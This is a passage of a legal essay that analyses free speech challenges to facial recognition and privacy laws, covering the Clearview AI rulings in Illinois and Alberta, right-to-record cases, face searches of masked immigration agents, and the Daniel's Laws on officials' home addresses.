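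Her finding that faceprints are not public is more open to attack. Anyone with the right software can compute one from a public photo. If data is nonpublic merely because someone had to work it out, then the diabetes that a model infers from forum posts is nonpublic too, and states could defend many limits on inferences from public data on the same ground. A court could avoid going that far by relying on the legislature's own reason, that a faceprint works as a permanent key to a person's other records, because few inferences work that way.

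Both rulings came on motions to dismiss, where a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks only whether they could win if so. EFF quotes the federal opinion as explaining that facial biometrics pose "a grave and immediate danger to privacy, individual autonomy, and liberty", but in that passage Coleman was restating the plaintiffs' allegations. Neither judge had heard evidence on how often faceprints cause harm or whether an opt-out would work. Both rulings, like the one in *King*, also come from trial courts.

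### Is making a faceprint conduct or protected activity?

The ACLU and EFF both wanted Clearview to lose, and both argued for intermediate scrutiny, but for different reasons. In its brief to Coleman, the ACLU (2021) argued that BIPA regulates conduct, that faceprints are not publicly available information, and that the law passes the *O'Brien* test. It therefore did not ask for rational-basis review. It accepted that limiting what Clearview may measure has some effect on what Clearview can tell its customers, but treated that effect as incidental.

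EFF started from the opposite premise, that the First Amendment protects collecting and creating information because people cannot speak without it. It cited the right to read in libraries and the right to record police officers on duty. On this view, making a faceprint gets some protection because it involves collecting information about the shape of a face and creating a numerical description of it. EFF gave two reasons for applying a less demanding test to Clearview. Its faceprints do not address a matter of public concern, because nearly all the people in its database have nothing to do with any public issue. Its interests are also purely economic, since it sells matches to selected customers whose contracts forbid them to pass the results on.

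EFF's argument about public concern depends on which moment a court examines. Copying a photo of someone's birthday party involves no public issue, but a detective who searches the database for a robbery suspect is investigating crime, which courts regularly treat as a matter of public concern. EFF's argument works if judges look at the billions of people whose faces Clearview stores, but it is weaker if they look at the handful whom customers search for. BIPA favours the first approach because it requires consent at the moment of collection. The argument about economic motives has the weakness already seen in *King*, because newspapers and trade journals also sell information for profit.

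The ACLU's route is simpler, but *Chiles* has made it riskier since 2026, because a state can no longer rely on calling the regulated activity "conduct". Clearview still differs from a counsellor who only talks, because its computers copy and measure billions of faces before the company tells any customer anything. The plaintiffs could object to the measuring even if nobody ran a search. In November 2022, a California state judge went further than the ACLU and ruled that Clearview's alleged conduct was not protected speech at all (Simpson, 2022, *Clearview AI Can't Toss Privacy Suit On Free Speech Grounds*).

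The choice between the ACLU's and EFF's theories would matter most to people other than Clearview. EFF gives the example of a journalist or police reformer who uses faceprints to name an officer filmed beating a protester. Under the ACLU's theory, the journalist would be doing the same thing as Clearview and could expect the same *O'Brien* test. Under EFF's, the journalist would be gathering information on a matter of public concern and would have a good claim to strict scrutiny. EFF's theory protects speech better, but it requires courts to treat users of the same technology differently depending on how important their subject is.

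Volokh and Bambauer, whose theories favour a right to share or create knowledge, supported Clearview in the state case, as did a First Amendment clinic at Duke University. The ACLU answered them in an additional brief, *Plaintiffs' Surreply to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. Clearview's defence therefore had serious academic backing, but Bambauer's own test would still let a state justify its rule by proving a serious harm.

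Free speech interests also favoured the plaintiffs. EFF told the court that officials could use faceprints to identify who attended a protest planning meeting or left an unsigned pamphlet on a doorstep, and that police in Miami had used Clearview to identify protesters. According to Tech Policy Press, the plaintiffs in a separate California suit, *Renderos v. Clearview*, include immigrants' rights activists who regularly protest. A court that weighs only Clearview's freedom to create information would overlook people who stay home for fear of being identified.

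### Is the defence live again?

Clearview and the ACLU settled on 9 May 2022, so no appeals court reviewed Meyerson's ruling. Under the settlement, a permanent injunction bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA. Clearview also had to set up an opt-out programme for Illinois residents. Its customers have since been federal and state agencies and their contractors.

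The federal class actions took longer to settle. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the parties agreed on a share of its future value. If the company went public or someone bought it, the people in the database would share the equivalent of a 23% stake, worth about $52 million on a January 2024 valuation of $225 million. The official overseeing the settlement could instead sell the claim to an investor or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Each Illinois resident would receive ten shares of the fund, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the deal, and the lawyers replaced them with four others.

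Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025. Two people who would have received only one share appealed with help from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. They objected that the settlement did not stop Clearview's business and that it turned the company's victims into shareholders who would gain if it grew. On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval for a different reason. Hamilton wrote that nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get the smallest share, so the court could not tell whether the division was fair. He saw no inherent problem with a settlement that did not restrict Clearview's business, partly because the ACLU's injunction already restricted part of it.

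Clearview can therefore use its First Amendment defence again, at least formally. Hamilton's opinion does not discuss it, and the case has returned to Coleman without instructions requiring any particular kind of settlement. Her 2022 ruling stands for now, but it only denied an early motion, so Clearview could raise the defence again once the parties have evidence, and could appeal if it lost at trial.

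Supreme Court decisions since 2022 would help both sides in such a case. *TikTok v. Garland* helps the plaintiffs because the Court held that preventing a company from collecting personal data is an aim unrelated to the content of speech, which is close to Coleman's reasoning about BIPA. Clearview would cite *Chiles* against the claim that faceprinting is only conduct. Courts would probably still apply intermediate scrutiny, which Illinois has a good chance of passing if it can prove the harms that Coleman had to assume.

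A trial seems unlikely because it would be financially risky for both sides. In 2024 Illinois limited damages to one recovery per person, instead of one for each scan, and in April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied that limit to pending cases, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Even with that limit, damages of $1,000 each for a million Illinois residents would total $1 billion, more than four times what Clearview was worth in 2024. The retired judge who mediated the talks said Clearview could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions, so the plaintiffs could win in court and collect almost nothing. A new settlement would again leave the constitutional question undecided by a higher court.

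### Alberta's consent rule

In Canada, the privacy commissioners of the federal government, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated Clearview together and reported in February 2021 that it had broken their laws. Alberta's commissioner then ordered the company to stop offering its service in the province, to stop collecting and using the images and faceprints of people there, and to delete those it had. Clearview asked Alberta's Court of King's Bench to set the order aside, and Justice Colin Feasby ruled on that request in May 2025.

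Alberta's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) sets two separate limits on companies. A company needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose information about them, unless an exception applies. Its purpose must also be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Feasby called this a "belt and suspenders" approach.

Clearview relied on an exception for publicly available information. Under a 2003 regulation, the exception covers information in a publication, "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper", if the publication is available to the public and the person probably provided the information. The commissioner read this as excluding social media, because magazines, books and newspapers usually have editors and are sold to the public. Feasby found that reading reasonable. That finding strengthened Clearview's constitutional argument, since a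 narrow exception leaves more information subject to the consent rule.

Section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects freedom of expression. Canadian courts ask whether a law limits expression and, if it does, whether the government can justify the limit under section 1, rather than choosing among levels of scrutiny as American courts do. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Court of King's Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality* (2025), the court found that a bot that copies photos expresses nothing by itself. But the Supreme Court of Canada had held that the Charter protects possessing expressive material, because people need it to form thoughts and opinions. Feasby extended that protection to gathering information, if the gathering is part of a process that conveys meaning to somebody. Clearview's process conveyed meaning when it gave customers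 their search results.

He then applied the *Oakes* test, named after a 1986 case. The extracts in Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer's commentary on the ruling, list four requirements:

1. The law must serve a pressing and substantial objective.
2. Its provisions must be rationally connected to that objective.
3. It must impair freedom of expression no more than necessary.
4. Its benefits must outweigh the harm it does to expression.

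Clearview accepted that giving people some control over their information is a pressing objective, and that a consent rule is a rational way to pursue it. It disputed the rule's breadth and burdens, and the evidence about Google was decisive. Under the commissioner's reading, search engines would need consent from every person they index, because they also copy pages with names and photos. The commissioner pointed out that websites can opt out of Google's index but not out of Clearview's database. Feasby replied that this made no difference, because the consent rule applied to both companies.

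Feasby traced the problem to how the exception was written. It depends on where information comes from, not on what a company does with it, so it treats an index of web pages and a face database alike. Someone who posts a photo without using privacy settings usually expects search engines to find it, and sometimes wants them to. Feasby found that the harm to search engines, which Albertans rely on, outweighed the benefits of the rule. He struck out the words about magazines, books and newspapers, so "publication" now covers anything a person has intentionally made public.

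### Why the order survived

Clearview won the constitutional argument, so it no longer needed consent for photos that people had posted publicly. It still lost the case because its purpose had to be reasonable, and the commissioner had found that it was not. MLex's *Clearview AI loses challenge to Alberta's privacy regulatory regime* (2025) quotes Feasby's conclusion that this finding "stands on its own".

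Clearview said its purpose was to serve law enforcement, but Feasby accepted the commissioner's description of it as identification and surveillance of individuals by a private company for commercial gain. He agreed that this purpose was unreasonable because Clearview had indiscriminately copied images of millions of people, including children, for ends unrelated to why they had posted them, and because a false match or data breach could seriously harm them. The finding did not threaten Google, since the test applies to each company separately. Clearview also argued that it could not obey the order because it could not tell which faces belonged to Albertans. Feasby held that the way a company runs its own business does not excuse it from complying, and he gave Clearview 50 days to report on its progress.

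Scassa, in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, doubts that the new definition solves the problem. People often post photos of others, sometimes without asking, and the exception still requires a reasonable assumption that the person shown provided the information. A company copying billions of images cannot check that for each face. Scassa also thinks Feasby might well allow companies to copy public web pages to train generative AI models, since people now use those models even more widely than search engines. Sookman reads the ruling the same way, provided the purpose is reasonable. That would matter much more than anything the ruling did for Clearview, but Feasby did not decide the point.

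The decision may not be final. The Alberta privacy commissioner's page on the case, *Judicial Reviews* (2021), lists a hearing in the province's Court of Appeal for 9 October 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. In February 2026, British Columbia's Court of Appeal dismissed Clearview's appeal against a similar order. That ruling offers little guidance on freedom of expression because, as the law firm Deeth Williams Wall notes, Clearview chose not to press the Charter argument there.

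### Where the courts agree

Coleman, Meyerson and Feasby all accepted that Clearview's automated process has some constitutional protection because it ends with the company telling a customer something. They also agreed that governments still have room to regulate how the company produces that information. None of them treated a photo's presence on the open web as permission for every later use. Coleman distinguished a photo from the measurements taken from it, and Feasby distinguished sharing a photo with friends from supplying a police database. Clearview complained to Meyerson that the law would damage its business and told Feasby that it could not obey the order. Both judges refused to excuse the company for problems that came from how it had built its business.

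The laws fared differently because Alberta's covered more. Its consent rule governed almost all personal information, so it applied to search engines too. The Illinois rule applies to measurements of the body but not to photos, so Google can index a picture of a Chicago wedding without breaking it. BIPA's narrower coverage helps explain why Coleman needed only one sentence to dismiss the claim that it was too broad.

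Alberta's reasonable-purpose rule would be harder to defend in the United States than BIPA. It lets a regulator approve one company's use of public information and forbid another's, and the losing company would cite *Sorrell* to argue that the regulator had chosen between speakers. BIPA avoids most of that risk by requiring every covered business to get the same consent, but it lacks the flexibility that allowed Feasby to spare Google while stopping Clearview.

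## The right to record, and whether it covers identifying people

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that making a faceprint deserves some First Amendment protection, relying partly on the right to record police officers on duty. Federal appeals courts have recognised that right in a series of cases about phones and microphones. Because recording does not itself communicate anything, the judges had to explain why the First Amendment covers an act that comes before speech. Their reasoning might also protect someone who runs face recognition on the footage, but later rulings on recording have set limits that would make that claim harder to win.

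### Filming the police in Boston and Chicago

On the evening of 1 October 2007, Simon Glik was walking past Boston Common when he saw three police officers arresting a young man. Another bystander called out that they were hurting him. Glik stopped about ten feet away and filmed the arrest on his phone. An officer told him he had taken enough pictures, and Glik replied that he had seen the officer punch the man. When Glik confirmed that the phone was recording sound, an officer arrested him under the Massachusetts wiretap law.

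A Boston court dismissed the wiretap charge because the law covered only secret recording, and the officers admitted that Glik had held the phone in plain view. Glik then sued the officers, and they claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit therefore had to decide whether the right to film the police in public was clearly established, and did not have to test a statute under any level of scrutiny.

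Judge Lipez (2011), in *Glik v. Cunniffe*, held that the First Amendment protects filming the police in public. He reasoned that it covers gathering information as well as publishing it, because it bars government from limiting the stock of information available to the public. Film of the police is especially valuable because officers have wide discretion that they can misuse. The right belongs to everyone, not just reporters, since many images of current events now come from bystanders with phones. Lipez noted that a state may impose reasonable limits of time, place and manner, but he saw no need to explore them because Glik had filmed peacefully in a city park without getting in the way.

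The next year the issue came up more directly in a challenge to an Illinois law that made it a felony to record the sound of any conversation without everyone's consent, even if the speakers did not intend it to be private. If a speaker was an on-duty officer, the sentence could be four to fifteen years. Silent video of the police was legal, so a person could film an arrest but not record its sound. The ACLU of Illinois wanted to record Chicago-area officers openly at protests and put the recordings online. Before making any, it sued Anita Alvarez, the Cook County prosecutor, citing a dozen prosecutions of people who had recorded officers.

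Alvarez argued that the First Amendment did not protect such recording. Judge Sykes (2012) rejected this for the Seventh Circuit in *American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois v. Alvarez*. She reasoned that a right to publish a recording would be worth little if the state could ban making it. A government could then suppress speech by restricting an early step, just as it could suppress newspaper reports by banning note-taking at public events. She distinguished the Illinois law from general laws that happen to burden speakers, such as one used to close a building where prostitution takes place, even if the building also contains a bookshop. The offence in that case has nothing to do with books, whereas the Illinois law made using the recorder itself the offence.

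Because the Illinois law applied to conversations on any subject, Sykes thought intermediate scrutiny probably applied and the law would probably fail it. Privacy of conversation is an important interest, but it was not at stake when officers spoke loudly enough for passers-by to hear. Alvarez had conceded that the ACLU's observers could listen, take photographs, film without sound, take shorthand notes of the words and post all of it online. Forbidding them to record the same words therefore protected very little. The court ordered an injunction that covered only open recording. In a footnote, Sykes wrote that secret recording raises stronger privacy interests.

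Judge Richard Posner, dissenting, pointed out that people often have private conversations in public places, where they rely on their anonymity and on other people's limited memory. He imagined a crime reporter with a phone following a detective and an informant from one park bench to the next, and a wounded person who has to ask an officer for help in the street. Posner was writing about audio recording, but his point about anonymity applies even more strongly to face recognition, because a stranger who remembers a face still does not know whose it is, while a search can supply the name years later.

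### Oregon's rule on secret recording

Since 1959 Oregon has required anyone who records a face-to-face conversation to inform all the participants, though they don't have to agree. The state exempts some open recording, including at public meetings and rallies, and lets people openly record officers on duty. Project Veritas, a media organisation that works almost entirely undercover, wanted to secretly record Oregon officials and Portland protesters. It argued that people who are told they are being recorded refuse to talk or change their story.

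In *Project Veritas v. Schmidt* (2023), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held, in an opinion by Judge Ikuta, that the law was content-based and invalid on its face. Eleven judges of the same court then reheard the case and upheld the law in January 2025, with nine in favour.

Judge Christen (2025), in *Project Veritas v. Michael Schmidt*, accepted the central idea in *Alvarez* and held that the First Amendment protects recording for news as an act of "speech creation." But she wrote that this protection doesn't extend to everything that contributes to speech. A law on logging, for example, may raise the price of a manuscript's paper without raising any free speech issue. Security footage that a shop owner regularly deletes may not count as expression, although filming a Stanley Kubrick movie clearly does. Christen left the cases in between to be decided later.

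Christen found Oregon's rule content-neutral because it depends on how someone makes a recording, not on what the participants discuss, so she applied intermediate scrutiny. Project Veritas argued that anyone who speaks to a stranger already risks having their words repeated. Christen answered that secret recording raises privacy concerns that are "different in kind, and more corrosive". A recording can last indefinitely, spread widely and be edited to mislead, and anyone can now use AI to turn it into a convincing fake of the speaker's voice. The rule was also narrow, since a person who knows about the recorder can choose whether to speak. Reporters could still go undercover and write down what they saw, as Nellie Bly did to expose conditions in an insane asylum.

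Two judges dissented because the law forbids some recording in places where nobody expects privacy, such as a loud argument in the street. They also thought the exception for police made the law content-based. Judge Mark Bennett agreed with the result but would have gone further than Christen. He saw pressing a record button as a mechanical act that conveys no message, and would have held that secret or unannounced recording is not automatically speech. Project Veritas (2025) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the law could apply in "wholly public settings". In October 2025, the Court declined to hear the case (Nanguneri, 2025, *U.S. Supreme Court turns down Project Veritas case against Oregon secret recording*).

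Courts applied intermediate scrutiny to both the Illinois and Oregon recording laws, and their scope explains most of the difference in outcome. Illinois required consent and punished people who recorded officers openly, while Oregon requires only notice and exempts that kind of recording.

### Police officers' details from driver records

In 2004, 21-year-old David Koschman died after an altercation with R.J. Vanecko, a nephew of Chicago's mayor. The police put Vanecko in a lineup with five officers who resembled him, and declined to charge him when witnesses did not pick him out. Seven years later the *Chicago Sun-Times* questioned whether the lineup had been fair. It printed photographs of the lineup and the officers' names, which it had obtained through a freedom of information request. It also printed each officer's month and year of birth, height, weight, and hair and eye colour, which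 it had taken from state driver records. Vanecko pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter in 2014, after a special prosecutor investigated him.

The officers sued under the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which forbids people to obtain or disclose personal information from driver records except for certain purposes. Congress passed it in 1994, after an obsessed fan got the actress Rebecca Schaeffer's address from California's motor vehicle department and murdered her. In *Dahlstrom v. Sun-Times Media, LLC*, Judge Flaum (2015) ruled for the officers in the same court that had decided *Alvarez*. He applied different standards to the newspaper's collection of the details and to its publication of them.

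Flaum held that the ban on obtaining the details did not restrict speech, since nobody has a constitutional right to see a particular government record, so it needed to pass only rational-basis review. The newspaper objected that *Alvarez* protects early steps in the speech process. Flaum replied that Illinois had banned all audio recording without consent, while the Act closed only one source of facts, most of which a reporter could learn by looking at the officers. He also thought that harvesting driver records, unlike using a recorder, is not a common means of communication.

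Printing the details was speech, so Flaum applied intermediate scrutiny to the ban on disclosure. He treated the ban as content-neutral because it depends on where the information came from, and anyone may publish the same facts from another source. The Supreme Court had never decided whether the government may punish a newspaper for printing facts the newspaper itself had obtained illegally. Flaum concluded that the government may do so in some cases, partly because a ban on printing removes most of the reason to break the law. He also found that the details added almost nothing to the photographs. He limited the ruling to sensitive information of marginal public value that the press obtains unlawfully. The trial judge later rejected the newspaper's First Amendment defence again, Courthouse News reported.

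### Is a face search like a recording?

*Glik* and *Alvarez* protect filming a police officer but do not address the steps that follow if the person filming wants the officer's name. Software must search stored photographs for matches, and a person must then decide which match is right and whether to publish it.

The argument for protecting the search extends Sykes's reasoning. A state that could ban the search could keep an officer's name out of the news without restricting any newspaper. A reporter who compares the film by eye with photographs on a police department's website is gathering news, and software makes the same comparison faster. The name may also determine whether the film leads to anything, because a lawyer can use it to find earlier complaints against the same officer. Unlike a logging law, a ban on face searches would apply because of the information the search provides.

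This is a good argument that a ban on face searches must pass some First Amendment test, but a weaker argument that the ban would fail. The Illinois law failed largely because the ACLU wanted to record only what a bystander with normal hearing could already hear and write down. A face search provides a name that a bystander could not learn by looking at a stranger. A ban on face searches therefore protects information that people at the scene do not already have, and *Alvarez* gives no reason to think that this protection is pointless.

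*Dahlstrom* suggests that the database matters too. If an app matched faces against driver's licence photographs that its maker had obtained illegally, the maker would be in much the same position as the *Sun-Times*. Most people would instead use a service such as Clearview's or a public face search engine. Both draw on photographs that anyone can view online, and Flaum's reasoning about government records does not cover those photographs. His other distinction, that a recorder is a common instrument of communication, may weaken if face search becomes common too.

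Another approach is to consider the circumstances of each use. Christen, citing law professor Margot Kaminski's *Privacy and the Right to Record* (2017), describes a scholarly debate over whether protection should depend partly on the place and subject of a recording. Christen also quotes an earlier article by Kaminski and Shane Witnov, who argued that privacy may help people develop new ideas and challenge the status quo. On that view, limits on recording can serve free speech as well as restrict it. The Oregon ruling makes notice a relevant circumstance too.

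Place, subject and notice are all harder to apply to face searches than to audio recording. An officer may be filmed in a public street, but someone may run the search at home a year later, against wedding photographs that the officer's cousin posted. The same film may show one person involved in police violence and a bystander who has nothing to do with it. Notice is the hardest to apply. A person who sees a phone recording can stop talking, which is why Christen found Oregon's rule so modest. But that person cannot tell whether anyone will run the film through a face search, and people in a crowd cannot easily hide their faces.

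Courts can still consider the circumstances, but these difficulties suggest that a judge would have to look separately at the filming, the search and the publication, much as Flaum separated obtaining the officers' details from printing them.

### Masked immigration agents

In 2025 many US immigration agents wore masks while making arrests. That August, an activist in the Netherlands told Politico that a group of volunteers had identified about 20 of the agents. The volunteers used AI to generate the hidden part of a face from the visible part, then looked for matches with a face search engine.

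Filming the agent has strong protection. *Glik* and *Alvarez* both involved officials making arrests or policing protests in public. The agent's name bears on a matter of public concern because it helps people hold the agent to account. A court would probably treat the search for that name as part of the same newsgathering, and Christen's remarks about "speech creation" support that view. The mask does not obviously change the analysis, since officials do not gain a right to anonymity by covering their faces.

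Sykes praised recordings as uniquely reliable because they are self-authenticating, but a generated face is a model's guess about features the camera never captured. A search based on that guess may return a convincing match with someone who has never worked for the government. The state's interest in protecting that person is stronger than its interest in hiding the agent's identity. A rule against publishing a name without further confirmation would also burden activists much less than a ban on searching.

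Senator Marsha Blackburn's Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act, introduced in June 2025, would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct a criminal investigation or an immigration operation. The bill does not mention AI and regulates only publication. It singles out one kind of fact about one group of people, so a challenger would call it content-based and ask for strict scrutiny. The intent requirement is its best defence, because a government may punish speech that forms part of a separate crime. That defence would be weaker in a case against someone who published an agent's name weeks later to support a complaint than in one against someone who posted it to disrupt a raid in progress.

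*Dahlstrom* would not help the government much unless the volunteers had obtained the name illegally. They use photographs that anyone can see, and the Supreme Court strongly protects people who publish truthful facts they obtained lawfully. But the government could point to the danger that Flaum took seriously. A police sergeant told Congress in 1994 that officers feared defendants would trace their licence plates to their home addresses. That fear is a clearer reason to protect an address than to protect the name of an official on duty.

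### Glasses that name strangers

In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's camera glasses to a face search engine and other online databases. Their system could find the name, and sometimes the phone number or home address, of a stranger in the camera's view. The students built it as a demonstration and did not release it.

As in Glik, a person wearing glasses that identify people on a train is in a public place, looking at what anyone can see. But the passenger opposite holds no public office, is doing nothing of public concern and may never find out about the search. The wearer may not intend to tell anyone the result, so the claim that the search is a step towards publishing is weak. Posner's dissent closely describes the passenger's position, because anonymity is the main reason a conversation or journey in public feels private.

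The wearer still has an argument, though it is closer to Bambauer's right to create knowledge than to the right to record. A law against the glasses would stop one person from learning a true fact about another, and could stop harmless uses, such as helping someone with poor eyesight recognise a colleague. The glasses' maker could add that it is only answering a customer's question, but a similar argument did not get the Illinois lawsuits against Clearview dismissed.

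### One ban for both

Suppose a state banned the use of software to identify people from their faces without their consent. The volunteers would object that the ban shields officials from scrutiny. They could quote *Alvarez* to argue that a state cannot justify a broad privacy law by pointing to privacy interests that are absent from their own case. For them, a consent requirement would be nearly a complete ban, because a masked agent is unlikely to agree. The company that sells the glasses could not make those objections. It would argue that the state should have chosen a milder rule, perhaps one that lets people opt out or requires the glasses to show a warning light. That objection is weaker under intermediate scrutiny.

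The volunteers' best course would be an as-applied challenge. Christen rejected Project Veritas's facial challenge because the conversations it wanted to record were a tiny fraction of those the law covered. Searches for the names of on-duty officials would likewise be a small share of all face searches, since most people on camera are private individuals. Winning an as-applied challenge would still leave the ban in force against the glasses.

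A legislature could try to avoid that lawsuit by exempting searches that identify officials on duty. Opponents would then argue that the exemption makes the whole law content-based, as the dissenters argued about Oregon's exception for police. Christen answered that Oregon's exception depends on who takes part in a conversation, not on its topic. An exemption based on an official's job is similar, though a court might find that a name is itself the content of the speech. Christen also wrote that, even if Oregon's exceptions had been content-based, the remedy would be to strike them and keep the general rule. If another court did the same to a face search law, the volunteers would lose their exemption and have to bring an as-applied challenge after all.

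## Home addresses: the Daniel's Laws

In July 2020, a lawyer with a grievance against Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, went to her house, killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. He had found the address on people-search sites, according to *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure of public officials' personal data* (Smalley, 2026). New Jersey passed Daniel's Law later that year, and more than a dozen other states now have similar laws. Congress passed a more limited federal version for judges in 2022.

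Land records, voter rolls and old phone books contain most home addresses, so nobody has to infer them. The Daniel's Laws still matter for inference laws because they test whether a government may stop a company from telling strangers a true fact about someone. In October 2026 a federal appeals court struck down West Virginia's version. Another appeals court heard argument on New Jersey's in 2025 but does not appear to have ruled on whether it is constitutional.

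### True facts, lawfully obtained

The data brokers' case draws on *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), in which the Supreme Court ruled against West Virginia. A 14-year-old had shot and killed a classmate at a junior high school. Reporters from two Charleston newspapers heard about it on the police radio and got the boy's name by asking witnesses and officials. State law made it a crime for a newspaper to print a juvenile defendant's name without a court's permission, and a grand jury indicted both papers. The Court held that if a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, the state may punish publication only to further "a state interest of the highest order". Protecting the boy's anonymity was not enough, especially since the law left radio stations free to broadcast his name. General Information Services later cited this decision to defend its report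 on Shamara King.

*Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) tested the rule on harder facts. A sheriff's department named a rape victim in a report and put it in its press room, where a trainee reporter copied it. The newspaper printed her full name, against its own policy. A man then phoned her mother and threatened to rape the victim again, and she had to move house. A jury awarded her $100,000 under a Florida law against publishing the names of victims of sexual offences.

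The Supreme Court threw out the award but declined to hold that the press may always publish the truth. It reasoned that Florida could have kept the name out of the press room, and that a law covering only "instruments of mass communication" left everyone else free to spread it. The Court also objected that liability followed automatically from publication, however reasonably the newspaper had behaved and even if the neighbourhood already knew the victim's name. Much of the argument over fault in the Daniel's Laws comes from this last objection.

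In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the radio case that Kennedy cited in *Sorrell*, a broadcaster aired an illegally intercepted phone call between two teachers' union officials, one of whom talked about blowing off the porches of school board members. The broadcaster had no part in the interception. The Court held that the public importance of the call outweighed privacy, but said it was not deciding about "domestic gossip or other information of purely private concern". Breyer and O'Connor, two of the six justices in the majority, wrote separately that they considered the holding narrow and stressed the threat of violence.

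Home addresses fit these cases awkwardly because they are true and brokers usually obtain them lawfully, but a retired deputy's address is seldom a matter of public significance. One reading is that the rule from these cases therefore doesn't protect the broker. Another is that the broker can still rely on the ordinary rule against content-based laws, which doesn't depend on how important the speech is. Federal judges in New Jersey and West Virginia have disagreed on this question.

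### What the two states forbid

Under New Jersey's law, police officers, judges, prosecutors and family members who live with them can notify a person or business not to disclose their home address or unlisted phone number. The recipient has ten days to comply, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. A court can award at least $1,000 for each violation after that. The duty applies even if the address remains available in public records, as FIRE, a free speech group that opposes the law, notes on its page about *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*.

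The law also let officials assign their claims, and nearly 20,000 of them assigned theirs to the company Atlas Data Privacy, which sent the notices and then sued. A business that ignored one notice for each of those people would owe close to $20 million, even if nobody was harmed.

West Virginia's 2021 law covers current and former judges, prosecutors, public defenders and law enforcement officers. Section E forbids anyone to disclose their home addresses or unpublished phone numbers when a reasonable person would expect the disclosure to expose someone to harassment or danger. The official and anyone else living at the address may sue. Under the text published by the West Virginia Legislature, a court may award actual damages of "not less than $1,000" for each violation, along with punitive damages and legal fees. Section E does not require the official to ask the publisher to remove the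 address before suing.

Section H of the same law contains a gentler procedure. Officials and their close relatives can request removal and, if the publisher refuses, go to court for an order and their legal costs, but not for damages.

### Why West Virginia lost

In 2024, Michael Jackson, a retired law enforcement officer, and others sued several people-search companies, including Whitepages, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. According to The Record, they alleged that Whitepages had published the details of thousands of current and retired officers without asking them. Jackson relied on Section E because he wanted damages.

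Judge Michael Urbanski ruled against him in August 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Strikes Down W.Va. "Doxing" Law Banning Publishing Home Addresses* (2025) reproduces much of the opinion. Urbanski held that publishing addresses is speech, citing, among other decisions, a 2010 ruling that protected a woman who posted Virginia land records online with people's Social Security numbers still visible. He then found Section E content-based because it applies to a web page only if the page gives a protected person's address.

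Jackson replied that this was commercial speech, since the companies publish addresses to draw visitors who will see advertisements. Urbanski answered that the same is true of *The New York Times*, and that a profit motive does not make speech commercial. He applied strict scrutiny because the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bound him, required it for content-based laws. He did not adopt the reduced protection for private facts from *Trans Union*.

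Urbanski accepted that protecting officials from violence is a compelling interest. Section E failed because existing laws elsewhere pursue the same interest with less burden on speech. Some states limit only what their own agencies release. Others punish people who publish an officer's address, but only if they know whose it is and mean to harass. The federal Act and the laws of at least nine states let officials sue private publishers, but only after giving notice, and most of these laws allow damages only once a publisher has disobeyed a court order. Urbanski thought Section E might be the most restrictive option available.

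Because Section E did not require notice, it also put other speech at risk. A site that lists people nationwide cannot tell which of them once served as a sheriff's deputy in West Virginia, so its safest course would be to publish fewer addresses of any kind. Urbanski also faulted Section E for having no knowledge requirement. He did not rule on Section H but suggested that it might survive, because it requires notice and allows no damages. The presence of Section H in the same law was further evidence that the state did not need Section E.

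On 27 October 2026 the Fourth Circuit affirmed *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters* (No. 25-2121). The panel held that the law unlawfully restricts speech based on its subject and makes data brokers liable in too many circumstances, Smalley reports. It noted that officials could sue without first alerting the business. It said Urbanski had applied "well-established" principles, according to Law360's *4th Circuit Says W.Va. Daniel's Law Is Unconstitutional*. The decision binds federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

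### New Jersey's long appeal

New Jersey's law has fared better so far. In November 2024 Judge Harvey Bartle refused to dismiss Atlas's lawsuits. He agreed with the brokers that the law was content-based but did not apply strict scrutiny. He treated the law as a privacy statute and reasoned that the Supreme Court had used a more permissive test in *Daily Mail* and *Florida Star*, which never use the words "strict scrutiny". One point in the law's favour under that test was that officials' addresses are generally not matters of public significance.

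Urbanski found this unconvincing, and his position is the stronger one. In *Daily Mail*, the Court used public significance to decide when the press gets strong protection. It did not suggest that a true statement loses its ordinary protection because few people care about it. The Court also decided both cases before it settled the modern test for content-based laws in 2015, so the missing phrase proves little.

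New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld the law in 2025 in *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick*. Charles Kratovil, a journalist, had learned through a records request that New Brunswick's police director was registered to vote in Cape May, two hours' drive away. He wanted to write about whether someone living there could do the job properly. The court accepted that the address was true, lawfully obtained and connected to a story of public significance, so the state had to show an interest of the highest order. The state met that standard, partly because the law requires notice. Kratovil could still tell readers that the director voted in Cape May, and the street number would have added little to the story.

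The ruling helps legislatures more than Bartle's does. Urbanski regarded the test in *Kratovil* as strict scrutiny in practice, since the court examined both the strength of the state's interest and the fit of the law. If he is right, a carefully drafted law against publishing addresses can survive strict scrutiny.

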